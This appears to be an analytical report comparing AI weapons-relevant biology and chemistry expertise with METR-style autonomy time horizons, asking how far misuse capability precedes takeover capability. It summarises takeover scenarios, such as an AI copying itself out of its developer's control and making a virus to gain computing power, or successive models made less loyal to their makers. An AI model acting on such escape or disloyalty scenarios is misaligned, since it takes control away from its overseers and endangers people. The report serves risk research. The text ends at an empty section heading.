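# Weapons Expertise and Autonomous Task Length in AI: Do the Two Trends Show a Lasting Gap Between Misuse and Takeover?

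## The two trends and the argument that joins them

Governments and AI companies test new AI systems for dangerous abilities, and two of the abilities they measure have grown on different schedules. One is weapons-relevant expertise, the knowledge and troubleshooting skill in virology, other biology and chemistry that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The other is autonomy, the ability to complete a long piece of work without human help. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows the difference in results from its tests of more than 30 advanced systems. At the beginning of 2024, models outscored biologists with PhDs for the first time on AISI's open-ended biology questions. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, though that rate had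 passed 40% by mid-2025.

Some people argue from this contrast that if knowledge comes first, an AI should be able to help people commit mass murder well before any AI could take control from people. On this view, the world would have some time to prepare for a takeover while it dealt with misuse.

### Models, training and agents

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Running the program repeatedly, one token at a time, produces an answer, an essay or computer code.

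Developers build such a model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A paper on viral genetics is hard to predict without some knowledge of viral genetics, so as this average falls, the model learns about the field along with grammar and style, without being taught biology as a subject.

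Pretraining text mostly records finished work. A published method or a working program shows the result, but much less of the false starts that came before it. A model fresh from pretraining has therefore seen a lot of what experts know but relatively little of how they complete long tasks, which is one plausible reason why knowledge grew before the ability to carry them out.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a human rater or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first used this mainly to make models follow instructions and hold a conversation. Newer "reasoning" models also practise on problems with checkable answers, and they write out their steps before they answer. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model attempts multi-step tasks with tools and earns a reward for success. This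 training could speed up both trends, though not necessarily by the same amount.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or web browser. Software around the model, which AISI calls a scaffold, passes the model's requests to the tools, feeds the results back as new text, and repeats this until the task ends. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over minimally equipped models. When AISI reworked the scaffold of one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A measured level of autonomy therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

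Long tasks are hard partly because errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Real agents catch and fix some of their errors, so this calculation overstates the problem, but it helps explain how a model can answer expert-level questions and still fail at a task that takes an expert an afternoon. Evaluators summarise an agent's ability to complete long tasks as a time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They measure task length by how long skilled humans take to do the work.

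### Misuse capability, takeover capability and the gap

Misuse capability is the level at which an AI materially helps a small group of people cause mass casualties. "Materially" is hard to define. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says its field has converged on a threshold of meaningfully reducing the expertise, resources or time that low-skill attackers need to create a biological threat. An AI could do this by providing specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction. The measure of this help is uplift, which is how much better people with the AI do a task than people with only the internet.

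Takeover capability is the level at which an AI system could take control from people and keep it if it tried, whether or not any system would try. A break-in that administrators undo the next day doesn't count. Loss of control, as Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) uses the term, is an outcome in which AI disempowers humans or causes them mass harm. Takeover capability is what a system would need to disempower humans on purpose.

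The gap is the calendar time between the first system with misuse capability and the first with takeover capability. With *t*<sub>M</sub> and *t*<sub>T</sub> for those two dates, the gap is

*G* = *t*<sub>T</sub> − *t*<sub>M</sub>.

A positive *G* means that misuse capability comes first, a *G* near zero means that both capabilities arrive with the same generation of models, and a negative *G* means that takeover capability comes first.

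*G* starts with the first capable system, whoever controls it, so it differs from the time defenders have. AISI uses "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. Strong safeguards can lengthen that buffer without changing *G*. Models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months, according to outside data that AISI cites, and developers find safeguards on downloadable models much harder to maintain. If terrorists have to wait for a downloadable model, the time between when they can misuse AI and when takeover becomes possible is shorter than *G* by about that lag.

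### The argument in four premises

The case for a gap runs like this:

1. Help with weapons needs mostly knowledge, because a person supplies the aims, the hands and the persistence.
2. Takeover needs long autonomous action, because the AI has to supply all of that itself.
3. AI systems' knowledge has grown ahead of their autonomy.
4. This ordering will last long enough to matter.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only an order. They would hold even if the gap were six weeks, so premise 4 is the one that matters in practice.

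In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that large-scale misuse of AI, particularly in biology, might be two to three years away. He placed threats from highly autonomous systems in a later, long-term category. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a speaker drawing on research done at OpenAI doubts that it is useful to distinguish misuse from threats by autonomous systems, because once AIs are agents, misusing one amounts to telling it to act autonomously.

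Premise 1, that weapons help is mostly knowledge, holds better for some weapons than for others. Anyone who wants a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon must also obtain materials, manufacture the weapon and distribute it, all without detection. According to the essay on Windows on Theory, bioweapons may be the most limited by information, since many would-be attackers may be able to get the materials and equipment. Amodei similarly testified that some of the steps require specialist knowledge that people can't find in a textbook or on Google, and that the models of 2023 could supply part of it, unreliably.

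Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* takes the opposite view. It argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory and sense memory that reading cannot supply. If she is right, the hands in premise 1 are what is scarce, and a model that knows everything mostly helps people who already have them. The historical record is too thin to settle this. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. She says this makes it hard to tell whether knowledge is the barrier at all. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare, which points to motive as a separate limit.

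The most direct evidence on premise 1 comes from trials in which novices attempt wet-lab tasks (tasks using physical biological materials), some with a model's help and some without. Transformer reported on a trial of 153 novices in which models from mid-2025 gave no significant advantage over the internet. But AISI reports from its internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because more diligent participants may also have asked more questions.

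Premise 2 fits best with stories in which one AI escapes and overpowers everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their story, an AI copies itself out of its developer's control, makes a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power, and keeps gaining power from there. That plan requires a very long run of coherent, hidden work. The premise looks weaker against the scenario *AI 2027*, in which each model helps to build its successor inside a company until one of them makes sure that the next is even less loyal to its makers. In that scenario, people extend the AI's reach themselves, and no single stretch of unsupervised work has to be very long. The writer on Windows on Theory, who discusses both stories, finds *AI 2027* much more realistic.

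Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* also ties the danger to how much AIs can speed up AI research, rather than to task length. It gives rough, very uncertain guesses that the risk, with basically no mitigation, is about 5% for AIs that make AI research ten times faster and 25% for AIs just able to automate that research fully. These guesses still suggest that a time horizon measured on software tasks is only one of the measurements that bear on premise 2. Others include tests of component skills, such as whether a model can copy itself to new computers, and records of agents that went beyond their instructions.

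The two capabilities also depend on each other. The virus in the Yudkowsky and Soares story requires weapons-relevant expertise, and a system that could carry out such a takeover alone could presumably also tutor a terrorist. For takeovers of that kind, misuse capability would arrive no later than takeover capability, though the gap might still be tiny. Misuse may also depend on autonomy. Robert Wiblin's interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange presents AI autonomy as "a key accelerant" of biological risk, because a wider range of people can attempt harm as agents complete more steps on their own. Perhaps a model that only answers questions gives unskilled people too little help, and real misuse capability requires an agent that can do what its user cannot. In that case *t*<sub>M</sub> moves later, towards *t*<sub>T</sub>, and the gap narrows.

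The AISI results support premise 3 as a description of 2023 to 2025. But the word "ahead" is a problem, because a quiz score and a success rate on hour-long tasks have no common unit. A quiz question is also a short task, so some of the contrast may reflect task length rather than knowledge. Tests of agents on in silico biology (biology done only on a computer) help separate the two, because the subject stays the same while the tasks get longer.

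What Amodei wrote three years after his testimony also complicates the argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he names cyberattack as the danger that had already arrived, with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He adds that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". Difficult cyber operations are long, multi-step work of the kind that agents do, so their becoming dangerous before biology is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge-heavy dangers come first. Amodei still puts biology ahead of autonomy, but he now suggests the gap may be short, where he had earlier treated them as separate categories of risk.

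For premise 4, how long the ordering must last depends on what people hope to do in that time. In 2023 Amodei proposed approaching the distant risks indirectly, through nearer ones "that serve as practice for them", and practice takes time to produce results. In the later essay he says that Congress can take several years to act. A gap of some months would be of little use to lawmakers, but it might be enough for a company to change its own controls.

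A long gap is not clearly good either. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) considers the window between AI that can speed up biology and AI powerful enough to control everything. It argues that biological danger is lowest when this window is short, but that a short window leaves little time to learn how to keep AI under control. The evidence on premise 4 is mostly about how fast time horizons double and whether agentic reinforcement learning shortens the doubling time.

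### What a stable gap means

Each capability arrives for the first time only once, so the gap between them has one true length, and "stable" can only describe an estimate of it. An estimated gap is stable if it persists under reasonable changes in thresholds, scales and training methods.

The misuse threshold is already in dispute. Company frameworks tend to set it at the point where a model can help non-experts, but most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Transformer reported that in exercises at Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research and confused novices. Setting the threshold at the point where a model can help a trained virologist could therefore make *t*<sub>M</sub> earlier. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, the research group Epoch AI has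 also complained that the origin of the thresholds in Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 is unclear.

The two trends are hard to compare because test scores stop at 100% and time horizons have no upper limit. Once a test is saturated, meaning so easy that it no longer separates strong models, knowledge seems to level off even if it is still growing, and autonomy appears to catch up. The knowledge trend can also look quite different when scores are plotted relative to the expert baseline (the average score of human specialists on the same test) instead of as raw percentages.

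Training methods enter through the growth rate. If a system's time horizon is now *h*, takeover needs a horizon of *H*, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*/*h*) months.

More agentic reinforcement learning could lower *d*, and the same training could bring *t*<sub>M</sub> forward by a different amount. The choice of *H* matters just as much. AISI estimates a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks and treats that as an upper bound. If one forecaster thinks takeover needs a working month of autonomy (about 160 hours) and another thinks it needs a working year (about 2,000 hours), their thresholds differ by a factor of 12.5, or about 3.6 doublings. That is 29 months at AISI's pace, or a little under 15 months if horizons double twice as fast. If the second forecaster expects takeover capability to arrive two years after misuse capability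 at AISI's pace, the first, using the same data and the same misuse date, expects takeover capability to arrive first.

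## Written tests of virology and chemistry

Nobody can directly observe *t*<sub>M</sub>, the date of the first system with misuse capability, so most claims about it start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a standard way of marking the answers, which lets evaluators compare models with each other or with human specialists. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

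Companies like benchmarks partly because they are easy to rerun on each new model, and outsiders can compare the scores across companies and years. The implications of a high score for weapons are harder to judge, and depend a good deal on who wrote the questions and what they were trying to measure.

### Where the questions come from

Epoch AI found that three benchmarks are used more than any others. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including biology and chemistry. Its makers intended it mainly for research on "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Epoch AI thinks many of the questions resemble those in a science quiz.

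LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to laboratory work. In one part of it, ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that was inserted into a published protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Epoch AI doubts that inserted errors closely resemble the mistakes people really make, and notes that an attacker could look up the correct version.

The third is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built for a narrower purpose. Its 322 questions, many combining text with an image, cover practical virology, especially troubleshooting (working out why an experiment went wrong). SecureBio chose dual-use methods, which can serve both ordinary research and harm, and left out overtly hazardous material. The question writers aimed for problems that come up in practice and that nobody could answer by searching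 the internet.

The emphasis on troubleshooting reflects a concern that ordinary tests miss practical skill. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that success in the sciences often depends on tacit knowledge, practical experience and the ability to connect scattered pieces of information, while many traditional benchmarks test whether a model can retrieve facts. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people seldom write down. A bread recipe gives the rising time, but a baker usually learns from experience which mistake makes a loaf collapse in a particular way. A model that can diagnose similar failures in a laboratory has learned something that textbooks mostly leave out.

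Written questions can still test only the tacit knowledge that can be put into words or pictures. Epoch AI notes that question-and-answer tests generally don't measure "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing the work. Olvera's objection that laboratory skill includes muscle memory concerns this kind of knowledge. The VCT is therefore evidence about whether a model could tell a struggling novice what to change, but not about whether the novice could then do it properly.

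### How experts and models earn their scores

A score of 50% on the VCT is a lot better than 50% on a typical quiz because of the question format. SecureBio recommends a "multiple-response" format for the VCT, in which the test-taker must select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones. With five statements there are 31 ways to select at least one, so a guesser would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-way multiple-choice question. Epoch AI compared published results and found that models do worse in this format than in either ordinary multiple choice or free-text answers.

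Free-text answers avoid the guessing problem but need someone to mark them. Human specialists are expensive and slow, so evaluators increasingly use other language models as judges, marking against a rubric written by experts. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this approach for biology answers in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. AISI uses panels of model judges for its troubleshooting questions and says that checking the quality of automatic marking remains a significant focus. Marking errors would also affect the comparison with humans, for instance if the judges preferred the fluent, complete style in which models tend to write.

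To set the expert baseline for the VCT, SecureBio gave virologists questions in their own sub-areas of expertise and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, according to the passage that Epoch AI quotes. That is low for specialists, partly because of the strict marking. Epoch AI also says the problems are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus, where two good virologists might disagree about the answer.

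AISI recruited people with PhDs in biology or chemistry "or equivalent professionals" for its baselines, and gives four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example of equivalent experience. A policy specialist may know a great deal about dangerous pathogens without having worked in a laboratory recently, so AISI's baseline is probably lower than what active laboratory scientists would score on the same questions. Outperforming experts on the VCT is harder, because those experts are virologists answering questions within their specialities.

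### Virology scores from late 2024 to mid-2026

The table below gives VCT scores. The first four models' scores come from TakeoverBench's public tracker, *Biological weapons development*, except for OpenAI's o3, where Epoch AI gives a more precise figure. The last two come from SecureBio's testing.

| Test-taker | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own sub-areas | baseline | 22.1% |
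| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 31% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | about 54% |

The o3 result drew attention because it was almost exactly twice the expert average, but o1 had already passed that average four months earlier. The best score rose about nine points between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, then took another fourteen months to rise ten more. Much of this slowdown may be because o3 was unusually strong for its date. On TakeoverBench's list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released five months after o3, scored only 40%.

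Because an average can also hide how the best specialists do, SecureBio (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with each human who took the test, and the model outperformed them all. It was the first OpenAI model to do so on the VCT and the second from any company, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group on 26 June 2026, also scored above every human expert, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In both cases OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous biology questions, so the scores measure what the models could answer without those filters rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

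SecureBio has written three sister tests, and the models' results on them fit the same picture:

| Test | What the questions cover | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | practical virology, with images | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | practical work on pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse | 64.7% | above every human expert |
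| World-Class Bio | 96 questions on knowledge that a handful of specialists hold | 53.2% | 68% |

The claim that models score "above every expert" on these tests rests on limited human data, because specialists often answered only a subset of the questions. On World-Class Bio, the one person who did better than GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions in their field. Individual scores from so few questions are noisy, which makes it harder for a model to beat every expert. The results are therefore still impressive, but they don't show precisely how far ahead the models are.

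The two-point difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the VCT is weak evidence of progress if two versions or test runs of one model can differ by six points, as they seem to on World-Class Bio. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on that test, while SecureBio puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5.

Refusals also distort the scores. Developers train models to turn down dangerous questions, so an evaluator has to decide how to count a refusal. Counting refusals as errors would make a cautious model look ignorant, but dropping them bases the score only on the questions the model answered. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen test but beat GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. GPT-5.4 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on that test while refusing 35%. GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing on three of the four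 tests and about 5% of World-Class Bio, so refusals distort its scores less than most.

These figures probably no longer reflect the most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as the most capable the company has broadly deployed.

### AISI's biology series

AISI's private tests cover both biology and chemistry, and their results start earlier than the published scores for the VCT, which covers only virology. AISI wrote two sets, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the subject. It normally runs each question ten times per model and reports the result relative to the expert baseline, where 0 means equal to the experts and +0.5 means 50% better.

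On Biology QA, where the experts scored 38%, models in 2022 stood at −0.4. They passed the experts at the beginning of 2024 and reached +0.6 in 2025. Converting back to raw scores gives

38% × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 23% and 38% × (1 + 0.6) ≈ 61%.

In about three years, the best models went from answering fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly to answering about three-fifths.

AISI also separately scored the questions that imitate problems arising during an experiment. The first model to beat the experts at troubleshooting appeared in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested could do it. The experts scored 44%, and the best systems scored almost 90% higher than that, or roughly 84%. This is much closer to full marks than the VCT results, though both tests are about troubleshooting. The most likely reason is that SecureBio's questions are harder or its marking is stricter.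 The claim that "models can troubleshoot experiments" therefore has a definite meaning only for a particular set of questions.

Text-only questions require the person asking to describe what has gone wrong, which a beginner often can't do. AISI therefore wrote another set that pairs photographs with questions a novice would ask, such as how to read an instrument or whether a dish shows contamination. On three such tasks the experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. Until shortly before AISI published, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would, but in mid-2025 they beat the experts on these questions for the first time.

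AISI also had models write whole protocols. A panel of model judges marked each one out of ten, and a mark below five meant at least one essential component was missing. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked a selection of them in a laboratory to test whether the marks were valid.

AI overtook specialists in early 2024, mid-2024 or mid-2025, depending on which of these tests is used. This spread of about eighteen months within one organisation's results is as long as some of the gaps that people hope to find between misuse and takeover. AI overtook specialists first on general knowledge, then on diagnosis from a written description, and last on diagnosis from a photograph, so models reached the skills nearest to hands-on help later than the textbook ones.

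AISI published these results on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and they cover models released up to October of that year. SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol extend the virology record by about eight months, but not the chemistry record.

### Chemistry

PhD chemists scored 48% on Chemistry QA, ten points higher than biologists scored on Biology QA. AISI doesn't give a date for the first model to outscore the chemists. In its 2025 summary, it says that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in "chemistry and biology", but elsewhere it describes chemistry as "quickly catching up", so models seem to have first outscored the chemists well after early 2024.

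Part of this lag comes from the scale. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% better than the biologists but only 27% better than the chemists, because the chemists scored higher than the biologists. The graph would show chemistry far behind, even though the model might know both subjects equally well, at least as the two sets measure it.

The pattern reverses on the troubleshooting subsets, where chemists scored 38% and biologists 44%. Comparing the two subjects only by the ratio of model to expert scores would therefore set a higher human baseline for chemistry in one case and a lower one in the other. The raw model scores would be more useful here.

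Outside AISI, chemistry gets much less attention than virology. Of the three benchmarks that Epoch AI found in widest use, only WMDP has a chemistry part, and Epoch AI compares WMDP to quiz questions. SecureBio's four knowledge tests are all in biology. Companies tend to report a single risk level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as "High" for "Biological and Chemical risk", which doesn't show whether they would be rated "High" for chemistry alone.

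How much this matters for *t*<sub>M</sub> depends on what limits a chemical attacker. If biological weapons are the most limited by information, as the essay on Windows on Theory suggested, then a model with a high chemistry score removes a smaller share of an attacker's obstacles than one with a high virology score, since materials, manufacture and delivery remain. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) challenges the idea that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that one determined person can overcome the barrier, but it gives little indication of how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is a different problem from making a weapon that causes mass casualties.

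### Why a bounded score must flatten

Because scores stop at 100%, AISI's relative scale has a fixed maximum. Where experts scored 38%, a perfect score is 100/38, or about 2.6 times theirs, which AISI would plot as +1.6. The maximum is 2.1 times the expert score for the chemists' baseline of 48%, and below 1.6 times for the image task, where experts scored 64%. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a model that knows just enough to answer every question from one that knows far more than any human.

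Item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human exams, shows how the flattening happens. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Ability θ has no upper limit, but *P* does. When θ is close to *b*, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. When θ is far above *b*, even a large gain in ability hardly moves the score.

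AISI's biology figures can illustrate this. Assume, for simplicity, that all the questions have the same difficulty and sharpness. Going from 23% to 61% then corresponds to a certain increase in θ. If θ rose by that amount three more times, the scores would be as follows.

| Model | Raw score | Relative to the 38% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23% | −0.4 |
| 2025 | 61% | +0.6 |
| One further equal step | 89% | +1.3 |
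| Two further steps | 98% | +1.6 |
| Three further steps | 99.6% | +1.6 |

The ability grows at a constant rate down the table, but the gains in score shrink from 38 points to 28, then 9, then less than 2. A saturated test can therefore make autonomy appear to catch up with weapons expertise.

Real benchmarks contain questions of varying difficulty, so the curve flattens more gradually. They also contain mistakes. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect test-taker would score about 95%, and the curve would start to flatten earlier.

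Flattening from this cause hasn't yet affected the VCT much. Scores between 35% and 54% lie on the steep part of the curve, so something else must explain the slower progress since o3. Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4 described the VCT as saturated because the model had beaten the expert baseline. Epoch AI thinks this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and it is implausible that half of the questions are unanswerable. Experts score only 22% on the test, so a model can pass them years before its scores approach the ceiling.

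Most other public biology benchmarks can measure little further improvement. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below the human baselines in early 2023, but within about two years were close to full marks on most of the multiple-choice tests. By then, LAB-Bench and WMDP, two of the three most popular, were largely saturated.

*Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, found that leading models outperformed experts on various biology benchmarks. A later RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), applied item response theory to benchmark data to find out what newer models could do that older ones couldn't. Many tasks were no longer informative because strong models all did equally well on them. A harder group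 of tasks still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in this group, which in theory matters most for real-world risk.

An overall average can therefore badly understate recent progress. For example, every modern model might get the same 80 questions right on a 100-question test. If a new model gets 12 of the other 20 right, up from 4, its total rises from 84% to 92%. A reader would see a modest gain of eight points, even though the score on the questions that still matter tripled. Focusing only on the hard questions, however, could overstate the change in real danger, because the link between the two is a theory that benchmark data can't confirm.

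One remedy for saturated tests is to keep writing harder ones, such as World-Class Bio, where GPT-5.6 Sol improved most over GPT-5.5. SecureBio also runs a public dashboard of more than three years of results from nine companies, all produced with the same testing procedure, partly to detect when a test saturates. But replacing tests breaks the long series of results, which makes it difficult to tell whether the gap between a 2024 model and a 2026 model is larger than the gap between the 2024 model and its predecessor.

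### What a high score says about weapons

Epoch AI's main complaint is that good benchmark results are ambiguous, because benchmarks "practically always fail to reflect the complexities of the real world". A model that does badly on them, by contrast, probably adds little risk. On this argument, the dates on which models passed the experts are roughly the earliest that *t*<sub>M</sub> could have come, and it may have come later. But *t*<sub>M</sub> could also have come before those dates, because a model somewhat worse than a virologist could still know far more than a novice, and so might in principle give material help before it passes any expert baseline.

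AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly qualifies its own results, saying that knowledge alone is far from sufficient for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also finds marked improvement across biological benchmarks but says the implications for actual risk to society remain unclear.

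Sceptics raise two objections that go further. One is that no written test measures somatic skill. Epoch AI replies that expert virologists don't seem to consider a lack of this skill a much bigger obstacle than others, and that the VCT does cover other parts of tacit knowledge. Anyone who thought tacit knowledge in general was the barrier should therefore have become more worried as the scores rose.

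The other objection, from virologists whom Epoch AI quotes, is that the laboratories needed for synthetic virology are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". Question sets barely measure this obstacle. Epoch AI answers that quite a lot of people already have access to such facilities, legally or otherwise, and that some biological weapons may not require them. It considers both objections valid but doesn't think they rule out the concern.

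Brent and McKelvey criticize the same benchmarks for the opposite reason. They argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on inadequate benchmarks and on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Epoch AI worries instead that people will read too much danger into high scores. Both positions still imply that a benchmark is a poor basis for judging a model safe once the model does well on it, and all the leading models now do well on the VCT.

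The disagreement is over the burden of proof, which Anthropic put on showing that a model was safe. When it released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Epoch AI thinks the existing tests gave no strong evidence that the model could do this, but that Anthropic was largely right to act anyway. If the date of those protections is used as *t*<sub>M</sub>, it marks when Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the capability, which may be some time before a model had it.

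Outsiders also find it hard to check what the companies report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the documentation for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the most detailed available, and found that each included useful details that the others left out. Epoch AI found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological risk tests. It accepts that secrecy about dangerous content is sometimes justified, but says companies also leave out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores. Because a worrying result would oblige companies to add safeguards, they have an incentive to test too little, so Epoch AI puts more trust in third parties. SecureBio's published tests of OpenAI's models in 2026 partly address that criticism, though they depend on OpenAI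 granting access.

However well a test is reported, a written answer is not evidence of what a person can do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) cites Justen's 2025 finding that leading models beat experts on tests of protocol development, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. In the paper's own trial of 153 novices, models from that period gave no significant advantage in the laboratory.

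## Measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish

Autonomy needs a different kind of scale, because a score out of 100% would soon reach the same ceiling as the biology tests. The most widely used scale comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI agents, then estimates each agent's time horizon from how long the people take and which tasks the agent completes. In practice, the tasks still limit how long a time horizon METR can measure, and by the spring of 2026 the best models were completing most of them.

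A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time the agent can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take two hours to finish a task that takes a human eight.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

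*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

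METR then timed people on the tasks. Its testers, professionals with about five years of experience on average, made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without human times, METR used researchers' estimates.

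Each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a sliding score, it sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. It also gives less weight to similar tasks so that a large family of them doesn't dominate the result.

The next step is to fit a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

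*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve to the agent's passes and fails gives *h* and β. Item response theory uses the same curve for exams, and in its terms ln *h* is the agent's ability and ln *t* is the task's difficulty. But difficulty here comes from human times, whereas item response theory usually estimates it from the test-takers' results.

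When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 50%. The horizon for any other success rate *p* comes from the same curve:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, though both had grown at about the same rate.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the original paper, the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds.

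The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, although its failures were on harder tasks.

### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

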